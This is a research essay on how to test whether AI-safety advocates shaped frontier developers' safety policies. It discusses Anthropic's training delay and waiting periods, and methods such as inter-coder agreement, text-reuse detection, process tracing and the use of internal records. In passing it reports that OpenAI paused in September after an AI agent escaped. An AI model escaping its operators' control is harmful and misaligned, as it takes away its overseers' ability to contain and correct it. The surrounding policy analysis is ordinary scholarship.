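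Lifland reports that, by the AI Futures Project's median estimate, the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the next training run should start from a better position. This also makes the commercial cost smaller than the length of the delay suggests.

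The group expects more from the 14-day waiting period. If Anthropic kept to it for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. (Gould and Bostock's longer estimates were for superintelligence, a later milestone.)

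All of these figures are medians and are highly uncertain. Those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so its effect might be smaller. Even so, Lifland welcomes the 14-day experiment, partly because it would give Anthropic practice at pacing.

Some readers suspected that the training delay involved no sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That may be its biggest sacrifice, since researchers' time is scarce and the move could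 last much longer than six weeks.

The commercial explanation best accounts for how small these measures are, since neither slows Anthropic's research much. It explains less well why Anthropic did anything, although a reputation for caution may help it recruit. Advocates' influence could explain why Anthropic chose a waiting period, because the AI Futures Project had been promoting the idea for months.

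Shared evidence broadly fits the delay, because Anthropic had been worried about faster AI research since June. But Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's pause in September followed an agent's escape. Anthropic's decision therefore looks more like a judgement made in advance, which is what advocates had wanted from safety policies.

The six-week delay also resembles the promise that Anthropic had dropped in February. The company decided that its alignment and security were not good enough for the next model and postponed training until they improved, which is roughly what the 2023 policy would have required. But Anthropic now chooses when to pause and for how long. It can pause when doing so would do it little harm, so this delay is weak evidence that it would accept a much longer one.

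## How to test for influence

Anthropic named a source for its Responsible Scaling Policy but not for its waiting period, and researchers can't find one by rereading the published essays. To find out how much advocates influenced the companies, they would need many more cases and a way of counting matches that doesn't depend on who is counting. They would also need some of the companies' private documents, but they could start most of the study with public ones.

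### Setting the rules in advance

The researchers should lodge their rules in a public registry before they compare anything. Advocates by definition work outside the frontier developers, so anyone who joins a developer would stop counting as an advocate on their first day there. Karnofsky's 2023 playbook would count as an advocate's document, while anything he wrote at Anthropic from 2025 would count as the company's. If a later Anthropic policy resembled the playbook, the researchers would record that separately, as influence through hiring.

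The study could include every version of every company's frontier safety policy, and every signed statement on safety by a chief executive, from January 2022 to November 2026. It could also include every document by advocates from the same period that makes at least three specific recommendations, whether or not it resembles anything a company did. An assistant who has not followed the debate should apply these rules, because someone who has will remember which documents match.

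The four cases already traced helped to suggest the hypothesis, so they can't also test it. Researchers could practise on them and save the remaining documents for the test. Future documents would provide an even better test. For example, OpenAI has not said where it would set its first limit on superintelligence, so researchers could list the advocates' suggestions now and compare them with OpenAI's eventual choice.

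The rules also have to state which results would count against influence. One is that company plans match advocates' earlier documents no more often than they match documents from people with no connection to the advocates. Another is that companies with close ties to advocates adopt no more of the advocates' proposals than equally advanced companies without such ties. If the researchers got both results, they would have to report finding no sign of influence, and could not attribute the results to diluted influence or a reaction against the advocates.

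### Comparison documents

An advocate and a company may both have borrowed from an older industry, so the study needs safety rules that AI-risk advocates had no part in writing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) cites suitable examples from two industries: a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration circular on system design, and guidance on probabilistic safety assessment for nuclear power plants. For banking, the researchers could use the handbooks that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency writes for its examiners.

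Coders would check each of the advocates' recommendations against these documents. Suppose an advocate recommends safety cases, in which a developer uses evidence to argue that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and a company starts writing them. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, so the company could easily have had the idea without the advocate.

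This check doesn't work for measures that make sense only for AI. Aviation regulators, for example, have no rules for machines that design their own successors, so a waiting period for AI systems that do this would look like an advocate's idea even if a company had invented it. The researchers therefore also need documents about AI from people with weaker ties to the advocates, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework.

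Some evidence already exists on how much the companies took from older industries. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit, which is routine at banks. The companies didn't copy another industry's rulebook wholesale, which leaves more room for the advocates' influence. But this is weak evidence of that influence, since a company might leave out internal audits just because they are inconvenient.

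Another check is to compare dates, since a document can't influence a plan published before it was written. If company plans match advocates' documents written after them as often as those written before, most of the matches probably reflect ideas already common in the field or ideas the advocates took from the companies.

### Grading the matches

A coder who knows that a paragraph comes from MIRI may be more likely to see MIRI's ideas in a company's plan. An assistant should therefore split the documents into single recommendations, remove names and dates, and replace telltale terms such as "AI Safety Level" with plain descriptions. Two coders would then separately grade each pair of recommendations as a match, a partial match or no match. The researchers could also ask the coders to guess who wrote each passage, since accurate guesses would show that the disguise had failed. An AI model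 could grade the pairs much more cheaply, but it was probably trained on the documents and might recognise them despite the disguise.

The researchers then need to measure how well the coders agree. A simple percentage is misleading because coders sometimes agree by luck. Suppose there are only two grades, and each coder labels 70% of the pairs a match. If they were labelling at random, they would still agree on 58% of the pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

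kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders actually agreed on 80% of the pairs, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often want about 0.8 before they rely on the grades. With 0.52, they should write clearer instructions and have the coders grade a new set of pairs. For three grades, they could use weighted kappa, which treats confusing a match with a partial match as a smaller mistake than confusing a match with no match.

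High agreement doesn't show that the grades are right, since two coders can share a misunderstanding. The researchers should publish a quotation and their reasoning for each grade, as Stelling and colleagues did for their 780 scores, so that readers can check the grades.

### Searching for reused text

Political scientists have traced American state laws to interest groups by looking for copied wording. Some groups write model bills, which legislators can introduce as their own. Jansa and Garrett compared model bills with state laws on self-defence and insurance coverage for abortion (*How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, 2015). They used cosine similarity, which scores two documents from 0 to 1 by comparing how often each word occurs in them. Oklahoma's legislators had copied entire passages word for word from a 2005 model bill by the American Legislative Exchange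 Council (ALEC), a conservative group, into their 2011 law on the use of force, and the two texts scored 0.948.

Jansa and Garrett then drew a network linking each state to the state or interest group whose text its law most resembled. On both subjects, an interest group was at the centre. Researchers could draw the same kind of network for frontier safety policies. If most policies were closest to Anthropic's, the companies had probably copied each other. If most were closest to METR's documents, the companies had more likely drawn on METR's directly. The researchers would still have to check the dates, because a group at the centre of a network may have taken its text from somebody else. ALEC, for example, began promoting its self-defence bill after Florida had passed a similar law.

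Cosine similarity ignores word order and can be too crude to distinguish documents on the same subject. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses it to compare AI policies with the items in a scoring rubric. On one set of ten items, the EU AI Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act have identical scores to two decimal places, although one regulates a whole industry and the other protects people who report problems.

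The Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences, suits this job better. It finds the best matching passage in two texts and tolerates small differences. Suppose each shared word adds two points and each differing word subtracts one. Ten shared words in a row score 20. If three differing words and then five more shared ones follow, the longer passage scores 20 − 3 + 10, or 27, so the algorithm selects the longer passage. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* uses this method because it can find one page written by a lobbyist in a 900-page bill.

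Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied the algorithm to about 500,000 state bills. The median score was 18, and only about 43,000 of roughly 225 million pairs scored above 1,000. To reduce the scores of passages made up of common legal phrases, they measured each passage's average similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen passages and multiplied its score by one minus that average. For example, a score of 200 would fall to 120 if the passage's average similarity were 0.4. In AI policies, this would discount phrases that nearly everybody uses, such as "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear".

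When Linder and colleagues checked their scores against lists of bills on the same policy, high scores very reliably identified related bills, but most related bills didn't have high scores. Journalists for USA Today and the Arizona Republic had the same problem when they compared nearly a million bills with more than 2,100 model bills. The Center for Public Integrity explains that the journalists' software would not flag a bill if legislators had copied the idea in different words.

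The AI Futures Project wanted auditors who acted "like privileged internal employees", and Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access". The proposals are very similar, but text-matching software would give them almost no points. Text matching is probably better at showing that companies copied each other's policies, or that legislators copied a draft, than at identifying the sources of an executive's essay. Finding no reused text in an essay would be very weak evidence against influence.

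Advocates may also have sent companies private memos with wording that never appeared in public. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* overcame a similar problem by using nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group, so a leak of advocates' memos could be useful here too.

### Comparing the companies

METR compares the frontier safety policies of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. If advocates influenced these policies, the companies with the closest ties to the advocates should generally have adopted a policy earlier and included more of what the advocates wanted.

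Someone who doesn't know when the policies came out should grade each company's ties to the advocates. They should use only records from before September 2023, such as investments by the advocates' donors, shared board members and joint research. Suppose they found that four of the twelve companies had close ties. If ties made no difference, those four would be the first four to publish about 0.2% of the time, since there are 495 ways to choose four companies from twelve.

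Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, and Naver followed later in 2024. The other seven had published theirs by March 2025, when METR updated its comparison, and most did so around February.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would count as closely tied by almost any reasonable standard. xAI is a plausible fourth because its founder, Elon Musk, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter. But xAI was among the seven companies that published in early 2025. If those seven share the same place in the publication order, 12 of the 495 possible groups of four (2.4%) would have an average place at least as early as this group's. Many researchers would call that statistically significant.

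This figure does not show influence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also among the companies building the most capable models in 2023. They therefore had the most reason to write a policy early, even without help from advocates. If those three would have published first anyway, the only remaining test is whether xAI published earlier than the other eight companies. xAI was in the last group to publish, so the apparent effect of ties disappears.

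Another difficulty is that companies that made the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish a policy before the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the seven later companies probably published when they did because of this deadline, so their publication dates are weak evidence about their ties to advocates. Only Anthropic and OpenAI published well before the Seoul summit, and two companies are too few for a useful statistical test. The researchers also can't simply subtract the effect of the commitments, because if advocates helped bring them about, those advocates influenced every company that signed, including ones they had never spoken to.

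Meta is a useful comparison because it was already building large models in 2023 and had weaker ties to the advocates. It published its policy almost nine months after Google DeepMind did, as we would expect if ties mattered. But Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed fears of human extinction. Scepticism like his could explain both Meta's weak ties and its late policy.

The policies' contents show even less of a pattern. In METR's December 2025 count, three of the four closely tied companies and five of the other eight set conditions for halting development. METR counted one fewer in March, when Nvidia was not on the list. Companies borrow more from each other as they revise their policies, so researchers should compare the first versions.

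All twelve companies in this sample adopted a policy, so comparing them can't explain why some developers never did. A better sample would include all twenty companies that have made the Seoul commitments, as well as developers that made no such commitments.

An experiment could avoid many of these problems. An advocate with a new proposal could choose ten of those twenty companies at random, send them a detailed template, and wait six months before publishing it. If those ten adopted the proposal more often than the other ten, neither their ties nor their position at the frontier would be a likely explanation. Some of the other ten might still copy the idea from a rival, which would make the advocate's influence look smaller than it was. An advocate who thought the proposal could prevent a disaster might also be unwilling to withhold it from ten companies for six months.

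### Comparing demands with outcomes

Political scientists often study lobbying by comparing what a group wanted with what it got, a method they call preference attainment. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes a version that allows for the decision-maker's original position:

influence = |group's ideal − original position| − |group's ideal − final position|

For example, Anthropic started with no waiting period and adopted one of 14 days. The AI Futures Project had suggested perhaps nine months, or about 270 days, so its score is 270 − 256, or 14. Annawang had suggested starting with 10 days, which gives a score of 10 − 4, or 6. The AI Futures Project appears to have had more influence, although Anthropic's wait was far shorter than the project had suggested.

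Dür also describes paired comparisons, which measure whose demand was closer to the outcome. Annawang's was 4 days away and the project's was 256. Dür warns that this method is unfair to groups with extreme demands, since they may have moved the outcome a long way and still be far from it. Neither calculation shows whether anyone at Anthropic had read either proposal.

Simple scores can also mislead because some demands matter much more than others. A group that gets only 20% of what it asks for may have got everything it cared about. MIRI could score high without getting what it cares about most if a company adopted most of its minor recommendations but carried on building superintelligence.

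A group may get what it wants without asking. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) reports a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organisations were more likely to say that policy matched their goals, even if they had done little lobbying. To allow for this, researchers could compare proposals that advocates lobbied a company to adopt with proposals they only published. If the company adopted both kinds equally often, the direct lobbying probably made little difference, though the advocates' posts might still have influenced the company's staff.

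Researchers can also ask the people involved how much influence a group had. But advocates might exaggerate their influence to impress donors, and executives had reason to deny that advocates influenced them in 2026, when the administration was attacking effective altruism. Dür recommends combining methods because they tend to err in different directions. Comparing demands with outcomes probably overestimates influence, since a group can get its way by luck. Process tracing probably underestimates it, since people often leave no record of a conversation.

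### The four process-tracing tests

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the documents, dates and testimony that each explanation predicts. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in whether a hypothesis must pass them to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

A straw-in-the-wind test can only make a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. For example, Fabien Roger of Anthropic gave the AI Futures Project feedback on its August post, which recommended embedded auditors. This makes it a little more likely that the post influenced Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators. But Roger may never have mentioned the post to Amodei.

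A hypothesis that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but one that passes may still be wrong. If Anthropic got its waiting period from the project's August post, nobody at the company can have planned one before seeing that post. An internal plan from May with the same rule would therefore eliminate the post as the source. If the earliest plan were from October, the post could still be the source, but so could several others.

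Passing a smoking-gun test confirms a hypothesis, but failing it weakens the hypothesis only slightly. Anthropic came close to providing this kind of evidence when it credited ARC Evals with the framework that inspired its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most influence goes unacknowledged, so the lack of an acknowledgement in the November essay is only weak evidence that advocates did not suggest the waiting period.

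Whether a clue counts as a smoking gun can depend on how unusual it is. Collier uses the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a murdered racehorse trainer had a surgical knife with him. The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if hardly anyone would carry one, but only a straw in the wind if carrying it was a little odd. The same is true of an unusual number in a safety plan, as likelihood ratios show.

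A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates its rivals. A single piece of evidence seldom does both, so researchers usually have to combine several. For the waiting period, they might need a complete set of dated drafts. If no draft mentioned a wait until a colleague circulated the project's post, and the next draft added one and linked to the post, the rule would be very hard to explain any other way.

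Even this would tell us only where the idea came from. In a 2019 addendum, Collier notes that seemingly rival explanations are sometimes compatible. Anthropic could have taken the waiting period from an advocate and chosen 14 days because a longer wait would have cost too much. The researchers should therefore separately test explanations for the source of the idea, its details and the decision to adopt it.

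### The records that could decide the matter

The stronger tests mostly depend on records that the companies have not published.

| Record | What is public | What the rest could show |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafts** | Parts of OpenAI's draft 2023 plan with Soares's comments, and the federal bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices | When a measure first appeared, and whose comments came just before it |
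| **Internal messages** | Very few, mostly through lawsuits | Whether staff shared an advocate's proposal, and what they thought of it |
| **Board papers** | Almost none about safety policies | The reasons managers gave directors, including what each option would cost |
| **Litigation exhibits** | Emails between OpenAI's founders, from Musk's lawsuit against the company | What the founders wanted before OpenAI had a product, and whom they consulted |
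| **Testimony** | Some sworn testimony from the same lawsuit | How executives explain their decisions when lying is a crime |
| **Documents obtained by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** | None of the documents that the agency demanded in October 2026 | How the companies discussed incidents and safeguards at the time |

Drafts would be the most useful of these because they record the order in which ideas appeared, but board papers would be better for testing the commercial explanation. If Anthropic's managers told the board in February 2026 that the company's promise to pause might drive customers away, that would be much more informative than its public reference to competition.

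The FTC may already be collecting some of this evidence. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Axios's source said each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. By October 26, the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

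The FTC is investigating possible harm to consumers, so its lawyers have little reason to ask who first suggested a safety policy. But emails about safeguards might still show who did. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. If METR received one, its correspondence with Anthropic could reveal which of them first proposed embedded evaluators. The public might never see this correspondence, since the FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case.

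Records from lawsuits can mislead because lawyers choose exhibits that help their side. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for emails in which OpenAI's founders promised to put safety first, and much less reason to look for ones about where those ideas came from. Missing records are also hard to interpret, because many of these people have known one another for years and an advocate could easily have suggested a policy over dinner without leaving a record.

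Advocates could provide some of the evidence, since they have copies of the emails and comments they sent to companies. Soares has published one set with Altman's agreement. Confidentiality agreements may prevent others from doing the same, but a researcher could start by asking advocates.

### Findings that would change the assessment

The table lists results that would make each explanation more or less likely.

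| Finding | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting period first appears in Anthropic's drafts just after staff share an advocate's proposal, with a link to it | Advocates' influence | Influence in reverse, for this policy |
| Anthropic planned a waiting period before any advocate had suggested one | Shared evidence or commercial advantage; influence in reverse if advocates then heard of the plan | Advocates' influence on this policy |
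| Company plans match advocates' documents no more often than comparison documents | Shared evidence, or common sources such as aviation rules | Advocates' influence |
| Closely tied companies adopt more of the advocates' unusual details than equally advanced companies with weak ties | Advocates' influence | Shared evidence as the whole explanation |
| Board papers show that managers chose a rule because it would cost rivals more | Commercial advantage | Shared evidence as the main motive |
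| A company keeps supporting a bill that is likely to pass and would cost it more than its rivals | Advocates' influence or shared evidence | Commercial advantage |
| Companies with no ties to advocates adopt the same measure soon after the same incident, without copying a rival | Shared evidence | Advocates' influence as a necessary cause |
| Advocates weaken their proposals after they receive money or job offers from the industry | Influence in reverse | Advocates' influence, where the company already favoured the weaker version |
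| Messages show that advocates and executives agreed on a proposal and its timing before either published it | Coordination | The view that they reached the same proposal separately |
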